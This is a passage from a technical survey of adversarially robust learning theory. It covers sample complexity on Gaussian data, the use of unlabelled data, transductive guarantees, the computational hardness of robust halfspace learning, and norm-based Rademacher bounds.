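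While noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√n, so the drop the adversary can cause falls below the signal once n exceeds about 0.64ρ²σ². A single example gives an accurate classifier if σ is at most a small multiple of p^(1/4). With σ at that limit, making the classifier robust takes on the order of ρ²√p examples.

### Why a better learner does not escape

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every learner, including majority votes. They draw each coordinate of θ from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector t whose coordinates have standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)). Given the data, new positive examples are centred on t and new negative ones on −t, with the same spread.

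If no coordinate of t exceeds ρ in size, the adversary can subtract t from every positive example and add it to every negative one, whatever the classifier. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The largest of p Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations, so this attack works until n reaches roughly ρ²σ²/(2 ln p).

The logarithm makes the bound weak at moderate sizes. For the numbers in the table, the bound shows that any learner with one example has a robust error of at least 29% on average over θ, but it is nearly trivial for two or more examples. Averaging may not be the best learner at these sizes, and the provable gap becomes large only in much higher dimensions.

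### How the cost depends on the data

Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each matching its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Again, one example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, while a robust one needs many. But a learner can first round every coordinate to +1 or −1, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and makes the classifier learned from one example robust as well.

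They suspect that this explains why robustness is easier on MNIST, a dataset of almost black-and-white handwritten digits. Adding a thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs.

For Gaussian data, *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) establishes how fast the best learner improves with more data. The rate depends on an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio s. The adversary subtracts a perturbation from the mean vector θ to make it as short as possible, measured in units of noise, and s is twice the remaining length. The lowest possible robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds s/2.

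The ordinary ratio does not determine how hard robust classification is. Two problems whose mean vectors θ have length 6 are equally easy without an adversary, but can differ greatly with one. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the adversary can change each of the p coordinates by up to 6/√p. If θ has 6/√p in every coordinate, the adversary can cancel it completely, and no classifier beats random guessing. If θ has 6 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the adversary's effect shrinks as p grows, and the best robust error approaches one in a billion.

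The best learner's excess robust risk is of order e^(−s²/8) · p/n, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The same formula holds without an adversary if s is the ordinary ratio, so an adversary increases the number of examples needed by lowering s. If it lowers s from 6 to 4, reaching the same excess risk takes about 12 (e^2.5) times as many examples.

The learner that achieves this rate subtracts the adversary's best perturbation from its estimate of θ. When the clouds are round and the adversary can change each coordinate by at most ρ, this means ignoring every coordinate of the estimate that is smaller than ρ. The averaging learner keeps those coordinates, so its robust risk may stay above the best possible even with unlimited data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions a 2023 finding that one classifier may be unable to minimize both the ordinary and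 the robust risk if one Gaussian class is more common than the other.

### Why this does not contradict the worst-case result

Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that their result contrasts with the Gaussian one, but theirs does not compare the two kinds of learning on the same distribution. Linear classifiers in a million dimensions have a VC dimension of about a million, so on the hardest distribution even ordinary learning to within 1% takes on the order of 100 million examples. On the much easier Gaussian clouds, ordinary learning needs only one example. Robust learning needs 26 in the example above, which is many times more than one but far fewer than 100 million.

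An adversary can thus take away much of what makes an easy distribution easy, but it cannot push the cost above the worst-case bound.

### Learning from guessed labels

In the Gaussian model, learning a robust classifier takes more inputs than learning a standard one, but they do not all need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. In self-training, a learner trains a first classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and trains again on the result. In the table's case, the classifier learned from one example labels 99.4% of new inputs correctly, so it will usually label all of 26 unlabelled inputs correctly. When it does, averaging the newly labelled inputs gives the same robust classifier as 26 labelled examples.

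The first classifier can be much worse than this. If a third of the guessed labels are wrong, they cancel half of the right ones, and the average keeps a third of the signal, but the noise still shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Carmon and colleagues' theorem requires only enough labels to train a first classifier with an ordinary error of one third. It also requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as there are labelled examples in their bound for supervised robust learning, whatever the dimension.

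The learner needs more unlabelled data when some of it comes from the wrong source. If only a fraction α of the inputs are relevant, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and so 1/α² times as many inputs in total. For example, if half the data are irrelevant, it needs four times as many inputs.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, first use the unlabelled inputs to find the direction along which they spread out most, which is close to the line through the two cloud centres. They then use one labelled example to determine which end is positive. This method needs on the order of p unlabelled inputs, compared with √p for self-training.

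They also give a reason to expect unlabelled data to help beyond this model. For any classifier h whatever,

R_U(h) ≤ Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x) ] + Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ].

The first term is the prediction-change risk from the earlier comparison of definitions, and it can be measured without labels. The inequality does not determine how many unlabelled inputs a learner needs to control that term over a whole class of classifiers.

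Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. They trained the first network in the ordinary way because it only predicts labels for unperturbed images. They trained the final network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the prediction when an image is perturbed. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

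| Training | Unlabelled images | Accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Self-training, then TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

This was the highest robust accuracy at the time. The last row shows that extra images do not help against attacks if the final training does not account for them.

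In an experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabelled images to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using the true labels of the added images raised it by at most one more point.

Researchers still use the Gaussian model to motivate training methods. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove again that on the order of √p unlabelled inputs close the gap. They use this result to support a method that compares a network's predictions on altered copies of the same training image. The theorem does not cover such copies, because they are not independent new inputs.

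### How many labels are necessary for any distribution

In 2022 Attias and colleagues asked how many labels a robust learner needs when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and the distribution can be anything. In the realizable setting, this number is governed by VC_U, the largest number of whole perturbation sets that H can label in every possible way.

An easier problem, in which the learner knows which inputs can occur, shows why. The learner can discard every classifier that gives two different labels within the perturbation set U(x) of any possible input x, since the perfectly robust classifier never does this. Any remaining classifier that labels x correctly is also correct on all of U(x), so ordinary learning is enough. The remaining classifiers have a VC dimension of at most VC_U, so the learner needs on the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labels.

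When the learner has only a sample of unlabelled inputs, it takes four steps.

1. It replaces each classifier in H with its corrupted version, which outputs ⊥ (always an error) wherever the classifier gives both labels to points in U(x).
2. It learns this altered class from the labelled examples, aiming only for ordinary error of at most ε/3. Call the result h₁.
3. It labels the unlabelled inputs with h₁.
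4. It runs a supervised robust learner for the agnostic setting on these newly labelled inputs and outputs the result, h₂.

The altered class shatters a set of inputs only if, for every labelling of those inputs, some hypothesis gives each input's label to its whole perturbation set, so the class's VC dimension is VC_U. The number of labels needed is therefore of order VC_U/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Uniform convergence can fail for classes that can output ⊥, so step 2 requires a more careful learner than ERM.

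The classifier h₁ is accurate on original inputs but may fail on perturbed ones, so step 4 is necessary. Since h₁ mislabels at most ε/3 of the inputs, the perfectly robust member of H has a robust risk of at most ε/3 against the guessed labels. The supervised learner outputs h₂, whose robust risk against those labels is at most ε/3 higher. Measuring against the true labels instead adds at most another ε/3, so the robust risk of h₂ is at most ε.

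The number of unlabelled inputs equals the sample size that the learner in step 4 needs. For the 2019 boosting learner, this is of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner reduces it to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because their bound improves when the best robust risk is small, and here that risk is at most ε/3.

### What unlabelled data still save

In 2022, even a simpler version of this method, which learned H itself in step 2 with order d/ε labels, greatly improved on the best supervised bound. Supervised learners now match that version. The remaining advantage is the gap between VC_U and the number of labels supervised learning needs, which is at least of order RS/ε, where RS is the robust shattering dimension.

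This difference can be arbitrarily large. In the earlier example of touching pairs, all classifiers in H agree on the original inputs, so the learner already knows their labels and only has to find out which input of each pair occurs. With N pairs, a supervised learner needs on the order of N labelled examples. Unlabelled inputs give the same information, so a learner that has them needs no labels.

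Unlabelled inputs replace labelled examples here without reducing the total amount of data needed. Attias and colleagues proved that labelled and unlabelled examples together must still number at least on the order of RS/ε. In ordinary learning, unlabelled data are known not to reduce the number of labelled examples needed in this way in the worst case.

For linear classifiers, the reduction in labels depends on where the inputs can lie. If they can lie anywhere in p dimensions and the perturbation sets are bounded norm balls, VC_U equals d, so the worst-case number of labels needed is the same as before, up to logarithmic factors. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and the adversary can move them by up to 0.1, VC_U is only of order 100, however large p is.

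Unlabelled data do not remove the need for improper learners. In the guessing game that every proper learner loses, all the labels are positive, so they give the learner no information. A proper learner loses because it has not seen all the inputs that occur, and for any finite sample size there is a distribution where this is still the case.

In the agnostic setting, using few labels weakens the guarantee. Let η be the smallest robust risk in H. The four-step method uses on the order of VC_U/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, and guarantees a robust risk of at most 3η + ε. The errors of h₁ count twice, once when they corrupt the labels used in step 4 and again when the output of that step is evaluated on the true labels.

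Reaching an error of η + ε takes at least on the order of RS/ε² labels, even if the learner knows the exact distribution of the inputs. Attias and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no learner with only on the order of VC_U labels can guarantee an error with a factor below 3/2 on η. If η is 10%, their method guarantees an error of about 30%, and no method with so few labels can guarantee much less than 15% for every class. They left open the best possible factor between 3/2 and 3.

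### Labelling a whole batch at once

In transductive learning, the unlabelled inputs are the ones the learner has to classify, and it receives them all in one batch. In the robust version that Montasser and colleagues studied in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, the adversary has already perturbed the test inputs, and possibly the training inputs too.

For each perturbed input z, the learner considers every original input from which the adversary could have reached z. It then looks for a classifier in H that meets two conditions:

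- for each training example, it gives the correct label to z and to all of its possible originals;
- for each test input, it gives z and all of its possible originals the same label, whichever label that is.

Suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line, the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.7, and the learner receives a test input at 2.7. The original input was between 2 and 3.4, so the learner rules out every threshold that splits that range. The classifier it chooses therefore gives the original the same label as 2.7.

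The classifier's error on the perturbed test inputs therefore equals its error on the originals, which the learner never sees. The adversary has dropped out of the problem, and the classical argument with two samples applies. With n training examples and n test inputs, the fraction of test inputs that the learner mislabels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

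For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this falls to 5% at about 2,550 training examples and as many test inputs.

The guarantee assumes that some member of H is robust against a larger perturbation set. Any input whose perturbation set contains z could be the original, so the classifier must give the same label to all inputs whose perturbation sets overlap that of the true original. For balls of radius r, this means robustness at radius 2r. In the earlier sample with negatives at 1 and 2 and positives at 5 and 6, some threshold is robust at radius 1 but none is at radius 2, so the guarantee does not cover an adversary of radius 1. When no classifier is perfect at the larger radius, the error bound becomes twice the best robust risk at that radius, plus a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

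In ordinary learning, one can turn a transductive method into a standard one by using part of the training set as a pretend test batch. Montasser and colleagues explain that this fails in robust learning because the pretend batch would need perturbations chosen by the adversary, and the learner has only clean inputs. An adversary who knows which single input counts toward the error can also choose its perturbation to fool the learner on that input alone. In a real test batch, every input the adversary perturbs counts, and the learner can use all of them to choose its classifier.

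The transductive method's linear dependence on d was an advantage over standard learning until Montasser's bagging result of 2026. A bagged classifier can label each test input separately and needs a perfect classifier only at radius r. The transductive method still has the advantages of using a single classifier from H and tolerating perturbed training inputs, whereas bagging assumes clean ones.

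## Can robust linear classifiers be found efficiently?

Even with enough examples, a learner may need an impractical amount of time to find a good classifier. Halfspaces are a useful test case because the amount of data they require is known. If the adversary can move inputs within a bounded norm ball, the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces equals their ordinary VC dimension. One run of RERM is then enough, instead of the many that bagging requires. RERM's running time depends mainly on how noisy the labels are.

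### Robustness as a margin

The usual perturbation sets for halfspaces are balls in an ℓp norm. Here p is the exponent of the norm and n is the number of input dimensions. The ℓp norm of a vector u is

‖u‖_p = (|u₁|^p + … + |u_n|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is the ordinary length of u. For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and for p = ∞ it is the largest of those absolute values.

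As before, a halfspace is robustly correct on an example (x, y) exactly when its score y(w·x − b) exceeds the most that the adversary can take away. For an ℓp ball of radius r, that amount is r‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The condition is therefore

y(w·x − b) / ‖w‖_q > r.

The left side is the margin of the example. If the halfspace labels x correctly, the margin is the ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary.

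Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = 0, and take a positive example at (2, 1). Its score is 10.

| Norm that limits the adversary | Dual norm of w | Margin | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (total change) | 4 | 2.5 | (2, −1.5) |
| ℓ2 (length of the change) | 5 | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | 7 | 1.43 | (0.57, −0.43) |

The ℓ1 adversary does best by changing only the coordinate with the larger weight, while the ℓ∞ adversary changes both coordinates equally. A second halfspace, with weights (1, 0), has a margin of 2 in all three norms. On this example, it is more robust than the first against the ℓ∞ adversary but less robust against the ℓ1 adversary.

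Minimizing robust errors thus means finding a halfspace for which as few examples as possible have a margin of r or less. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) observe in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* that this is essentially the classical problem of learning halfspaces with a margin, so algorithms for that problem also apply here.

### When some halfspace is perfect

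In the realizable setting, every perturbation z of a training example (x, y) imposes one linear condition on the weights, y(w·z) > 0, if we take b = 0 for simplicity. There may be infinitely many conditions, but the weight vectors that satisfy all of them form a convex set. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) uses the ellipsoid method to find a member of this set. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions and tests its centre. If the centre violates a condition, that condition rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

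For example, suppose (2, 1) is a positive example, the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 1, and the centre is w = (−1, 3). This halfspace classifies (2, 1) correctly, with a score of 1, but gives the perturbation (3, 0) a score of −3. Every robust halfspace must have a positive score at (3, 0), so its first weight must be positive, which eliminates half of all weight vectors.

The number of tests is of order n²b, where b is now the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution. Each test finds a violated condition or confirms that there is none. For a norm ball, the margin formula does this directly. For other convex perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues assume an efficient separation oracle. Given x and z, this oracle either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating z from U(x). A second ellipsoid search then looks for a point in U(x)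 on the wrong side of the halfspace.

U(x) need not be convex. A halfspace that is correct on all of U(x) is also correct on its convex hull, so the learner can replace U(x) with the hull if the learner has a separation oracle for it. The method could then cover rotations and translations of images.

Montasser and colleagues also proved a near converse. Any procedure that efficiently checks whether a halfspace is robustly correct on an example can be turned into an approximate separation oracle. A separation oracle is therefore close to the minimum a learner needs to measure its own robust error.

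### When noise flips labels at random

Under random classification noise, some halfspace has zero robust risk before each label is flipped independently with a probability η below one half. The flips raise that halfspace's robust risk to η, and the goal is to achieve η + ε. The ellipsoid method no longer works because the flipped labels may be inconsistent with the others.

A common alternative is to minimize the hinge loss. For weights with dual norm 1, the hinge loss of an example with score s is 1 − s/r if s is below r, and 0 otherwise. If noise flips the label of an example far from the boundary, the loss on that example becomes very large, so the learner may move the boundary to reduce the loss on a few wrong labels.

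Montasser and colleagues correct for this by using a loss equal to 1 − s/r multiplied by 1 − λ when s is at most r and by λ when s is larger, with λ slightly above η. Correctly labelled examples far from the boundary now have a negative loss, which nearly cancels the large losses of examples with flipped labels.

Suppose the noise flips a tenth of the labels, with r = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, so λ is about 0.102. Consider two points that the halfspace classifies robustly, at distances 2r and 5r from the boundary. Their expected hinge losses are 0.3 and 0.6, although the second point is safer. Their expected tilted losses are 0.18 and 0.17.

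The tilted loss is convex, so a variant of gradient descent can minimize it. For inputs with ℓp norm at most 1, the running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η), for any p from 1 to ∞. The guarantee is tolerant. If some halfspace is robust at radius r before the noise is added, the learner reaches robust error η + ε at radius r/2, or at (1 − c)r for any constant c > 0.

### When the noise is arbitrary

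In the agnostic setting, the labels may be wrong in any pattern. Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best halfspace's, even without an adversary. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify that random systems of parity equations are far from solvable.

Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax the goal in two ways. The learner has to be robust only at the slightly smaller radius (1 − ν)r, and its error may exceed the best by a small factor. If R* is the lowest robust risk of any halfspace at radius r, the learner must output a halfspace h with

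R_(1−ν)r(h) ≤ (1 + α)R* + ε.

With ν = α = 0.1 and R* = 10%, this allows a robust risk of 11% + ε at nine tenths of the radius. Inputs have ℓp norm at most 1, so r is relative to the largest possible input norm.

Their algorithm uses an online learner that makes at most M mistakes when some halfspace fits every example with margin r. The learner makes a mistake when it classifies an example with margin (1 − ν)r or less.

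1. Get a halfspace from the online learner and list the training examples on which it makes a mistake. If there are none, output the halfspace.
2. Otherwise toss a coin, and on heads output the halfspace anyway.
3. On tails, pick one of the listed examples at random, give it to the online learner, and return to step 1. Stop after M + 1 rounds.

The algorithm could pick an example that the best halfspace also gets wrong, which would mislead the online learner. But if the current halfspace makes more than 1 + α times as many errors as the best one, at least a fraction α/(1 + α) of its errors are on examples that the best halfspace gets right, or one in eleven when α = 0.1. If the algorithm picks only examples that the best halfspace gets right, the online learner must reach a good halfspace before it exceeds its mistake bound.

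One attempt rarely succeeds, so the algorithm makes many and keeps the best result. For α = 0.1, each round succeeds with probability at least 1/22, counting the coin toss. About 234,000 attempts are therefore enough to expect a success when M = 3, and about 580 trillion when M = 10.

The mistake bound determines how the cost depends on the norm. For finite p of at least 2, M is of order p/(νr)². For p = ∞, it is of order log n/(νr)². Since the running time is exponential in M, the logarithm turns into a power of n. With p, ν and α fixed, the running times are

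- 2^O(1/r²) times a polynomial in n and 1/ε, for finite p;
- n^O(1/r²) times a polynomial in 1/ε, for p = ∞.

Halving the radius r quadruples the exponent. At r = 0.5, ignoring the constants in the exponents, 2^(1/r²) is 16, while n^(1/r²) is about 9 × 10^13 for the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. Image attacks use far smaller radii. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the adversary can change each by 8 of its 255 brightness levels, r is about 0.063 and 1/r² is 254. Data are much less of an obstacle, since only on the order of M/ε² examples are needed.

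### A lower bound that has lost its premise

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that, for ℓ∞ and some constant ν, no proper learner with an error factor of 1.5 can have a running time in which the exponent of n grows more slowly than 1/r². Their proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH).

The proof starts from a puzzle with k unknowns. Under Gap-ETH, no algorithm for it is much faster than trying all combinations, which takes about n^k steps. The proof turns the puzzle into a learning problem in which a solution corresponds to a halfspace with unusually large margins. For example, suppose the halfspace has 100 weights of 0.01, each multiplied by a random sign. The typical score is 0.1 if all 100 signs are independent, but 0.2 if the weights fall into 25 groups of four that share a sign, as they might when the puzzle has a solution. The margins are of order 1/√k, so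 k is of order 1/r². A learner much faster than n^(1/r²) would therefore solve the puzzle much faster than n^k.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables N. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause involves three variables. Under Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis, exponential time is needed even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

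In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted ETH and its strong form, SETH, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The algorithm decides 3-SAT in time 2^O(N log log N/√log N), up to a polynomial factor, and this exponent grows more slowly than N. Gap-ETH is also false, because any algorithm that decides satisfiability can separate its two cases.

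The ℓ∞ lower bound is therefore no longer supported, and neither is the conclusion that ℓ∞ is inherently harder than finite p. The nearly matching lower bound for finite p, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, assumed ETH and is also no longer supported.

Refuting the hypothesis would not by itself give a faster learner. Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, and the proof here only converts puzzles into learning problems. The new algorithm also has no practical use for such puzzles. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

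### What adversarial training achieves

Gradient descent is much faster than these algorithms, but its guarantees are weaker. For halfspaces, adversarial training can find the worst perturbation of each example exactly, using the margin formula. The only remaining question is whether gradient descent on the perturbed examples leads to a low robust risk. Earlier proofs of low robust risk required a halfspace that separates the data perfectly with a margin. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) removed this requirement.

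They assume instead that the inputs are not too concentrated near any hyperplane through the origin. Isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy this assumption. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as for Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex sets. It is isotropic if it has mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

With a standard convex loss, adversarial training comes close to the lowest possible robust loss, but a low loss does not ensure a correspondingly low number of robust errors. A sigmoidal loss, which levels off for badly misclassified examples, is not convex but gives better bounds. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the guarantees on robust risk are as follows.

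| Loss | ℓ2 adversary | ℓ∞ adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | √R* | n^(1/4)√R* + n^(1/2)R* |
| Sigmoidal | R* | n^(1/4)R* |

If R* = 1% and n = 10,000, and we ignore the constants, the convex loss gives a bound of 10% for ℓ2 and one above 100%, and so useless, for ℓ∞. The sigmoidal loss gives bounds of 1% and 10%, respectively. The factor n^(1/4) in the last entry is for the worst case, in which the best halfspace relies on very few coordinates. The factor disappears if the halfspace's weights are spread evenly over all coordinates.

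These bounds are multiples of R*, so more data cannot bring the guarantee down to R*. They also require solving the inner search exactly, which is generally intractable for neural networks.

### Polynomials with a correction

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) removes the multiplicative factor on the error by allowing an improper learner. The adversary can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to r, and the input distribution is isotropic and log-concave with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The learned classifier's ordinary error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume (the prediction-change risk defined earlier) is O(r + ε).

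The robust risk is at most the sum of the standard risk and the boundary volume. This bound differs from the usual agnostic guarantee of R* + ε by a term proportional to r. However, halfspaces themselves have a boundary volume of that order. For a standard Gaussian and r = 0.1, about 8% of inputs lie within distance r of a boundary through the origin.

Lange and Vasilyan start from a standard method for agnostic learning without an adversary, which fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts its sign. Small perturbations can change the predictions of such a classifier on many inputs. For example, suppose it predicts the sign of the product of 100 coordinates, each an independent standard Gaussian. An adversary can reverse the prediction by changing the sign of the coordinate nearest zero, and a radius of 0.01 is enough to do this for 55% of inputs. Lange and Vasilyan therefore add three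 steps to the method.

- They fit the polynomial under constraints that limit how often random noise changes its prediction, on average and at individual points. The constraints are convex, so the fit remains tractable.
- They turn the polynomial's values into labels with a cut-off. A single cut-off may not preserve accuracy and both kinds of stability together, so they divide the space into four slabs along a random direction and choose a separate cut-off for each.
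- They smooth the result. If random noise around an input changes the label too often, the classifier switches its answer there.

The algorithm needs n^Õ(1/ε²) examples and a similar amount of time, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in n for fixed ε, but for ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100 even without those factors. The best agnostic algorithm that Lange and Vasilyan cite for the problem without an adversary has the same running time, so robustness is not the reason for the large exponent. A lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, nearly matches this running time. The lower bound does not depend on ETH or any similar hypothesis.

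### Quadratic classifiers

Robust learning becomes much harder for classifiers only slightly more complex than halfspaces. A degree-2 polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial, so its boundary can be an ellipse or a hyperbola. Without an adversary, a learner can add every square and product of coordinates as a new feature and find a halfspace over the original and new features together. With 100 coordinates there are 5,150 features in total, which linear programming can handle.

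The separation-oracle method also applies to features, but it needs an oracle for the convex hull of all feature vectors that the adversary can reach. For an ℓ∞ adversary, even checking one classifier on one example can be as hard as splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is a classic NP-hard problem. To see this, give each node i a coordinate zᵢ, and let the polynomial be the sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)²/4 over all links. If the adversary starts from the all-zeros input and can change each coordinate by up to 1, the polynomial's largest value is the number of links between the groups in the best split. For a triangle, this is 2. A classifier that answers "positive" when the polynomial is below t is therefore robustly correct at zero exactly when no split has t or more links between the groups.

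In 2019, Pranjal Awasthi, Abhratanu Dutta and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan proved that robust learning can be hard too, which does not follow from the hardness of checking alone. As Montasser and colleagues report the result, robustly learning degree-2 polynomial threshold functions against ℓ∞ perturbations is intractable even in the realizable setting, and even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. The three also gave an efficient algorithm for halfspaces in that setting.

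The hardness result assumes that NP ≠ RP, meaning that randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. The refutation of ETH does not contradict this assumption, because the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. Lange and Vasilyan also credit the 2019 paper with a robust learning algorithm for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions. If NP ≠ RP, that algorithm's guarantee must be weaker than full robustness at the original radius.

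## What do norm-based bounds say about linear models and neural networks?

VC bounds for a network grow with its number of connections, even if the weights are tiny. Norm-based bounds depend instead on the size of the weights and inputs. For halfspaces, the adversarial VC dimension under a norm-ball adversary equals the standard VC dimension, but norm-based bounds for linear classifiers do show an effect of the adversary.

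### Fitting random signs

Most of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. Give each of m examples a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class F on these examples is

R(F) = average over σ of max over f in F of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

For example, thresholds with outputs +1 and −1 can exactly match three of the four sign patterns on two points, which gives a fit of 1 for each. The best fit to the remaining pattern is 0, so the complexity, which is the average of the four best fits, is 3/4. A single fixed classifier has complexity 0, and a class that produces every pattern has complexity 1.

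Adversarial Rademacher complexity applies the same definition to each classifier's worst loss over U(x). If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

robust risk ≤ robust training loss + 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where R is the complexity of these worst-case losses. A common choice is the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and falls steadily to 0 as the score rises to a margin γ. The complexity of the losses is then at most 1/γ times the complexity of the scores, which is easier to calculate.

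### A new way to fit noise

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, calculated it for linear scores w·x and an ℓ∞ adversary of radius r. As in the Gaussian example, this adversary can lower the score of every example by r‖w‖₁, so the class now fits the random signs with

(1/m) Σᵢ σᵢyᵢ w·xᵢ − r‖w‖₁ · (σ₁ + … + σ_m)/m.

The first part is the same as without an adversary. The second part lets the class fit noise in a new way. When most of the random signs are negative, lowering all the scores together improves the fit, and the adversary lowers them most for a classifier with a large ℓ1 norm. The sum of m random signs is typically about √m in size, so the gain is of order r/√m times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class.

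Suppose the class contains all weight vectors with ‖w‖_s ≤ W, and there are n input dimensions. The ℓ1 norm is largest when the weights are spread evenly over all coordinates, where it equals W n^(1−1/s). Yin and colleagues proved that for some universal constant c,

max( R, c·rW n^(1−1/s)/√m ) ≤ R_adv ≤ R + rW n^(1−1/s)/√m,

where R and R_adv are the complexities of the scores without and with the adversary. If the limit is on the length of w (s = 2), the adversary's term grows like √n.

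For example, if the weights have length at most 1, the images have length 10, the adversary has radius 0.1 and there are 1,000 training examples, the ordinary complexity is at most 10/√1,000, or about 0.32. The adversary adds at most 0.1 × √784/√1,000, or about 0.09, for images of 784 pixels, and at most twice as much for images of 3,136 pixels. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap for 784 pixels is 94% with 1,000 examples and 9.4% with 100,000.

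The adversary's term is therefore the smaller one here, even though it includes the factor √n. The longest ℓ∞ perturbation has length r√n, which is 2.8 in this case. The adversary can more than double the usual bound only if this length exceeds that of the inputs.

If we limit the ℓ1 norm instead (s = 1), the power of n disappears. With ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the adversary adds at most 0.003 in the example, for any number of pixels, but the class is much smaller. A weight vector with ℓ2 norm 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28, and raising W to 28 to include it brings the adversary's term back to 0.09. An ℓ1 limit therefore helps when some good classifier relies on few pixels.

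The lower bound also shows that an adversary never makes linear scores less complex. Reversing all the random signs does not change their distribution, and averaging over the original and reversed signs cancels the terms in ‖w‖₁, which leaves at least the ordinary complexity. An adversary can make losses less complex, though. If it can fool every classifier in the class on every example, all the ramp losses are 1 and their complexity is zero.

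### Matching the weight limit to the attack

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to any ℓp adversary. The adversary then adds at most

rW · max( n^(1−1/p−1/s), 1 ) / (2√m).

Their lower bound on this term is smaller only by a factor of √2. The table shows how the term depends on the dimension.

| Adversary | ℓ1 limit on weights | ℓ2 limit | ℓ∞ limit |
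|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √n |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √n | n |

The factor is 1 whenever 1/p + 1/s ≥ 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the norm dual to the adversary's, or an ℓs norm with smaller s.

They also tightened the bound on the ordinary complexity R for s between 1 and 2. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, each with a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. For s = 4/3, their bound is then about 13 times smaller than the earlier one.

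### Why the layer-by-layer argument fails

For deep networks, the usual proof removes one layer at a time. It bounds the complexity of a network with l layers by a multiple of the complexity of a network with l − 1 layers, evaluated on the same inputs. With an adversary, the inputs are no longer the same, because the worst perturbation depends on the whole network.

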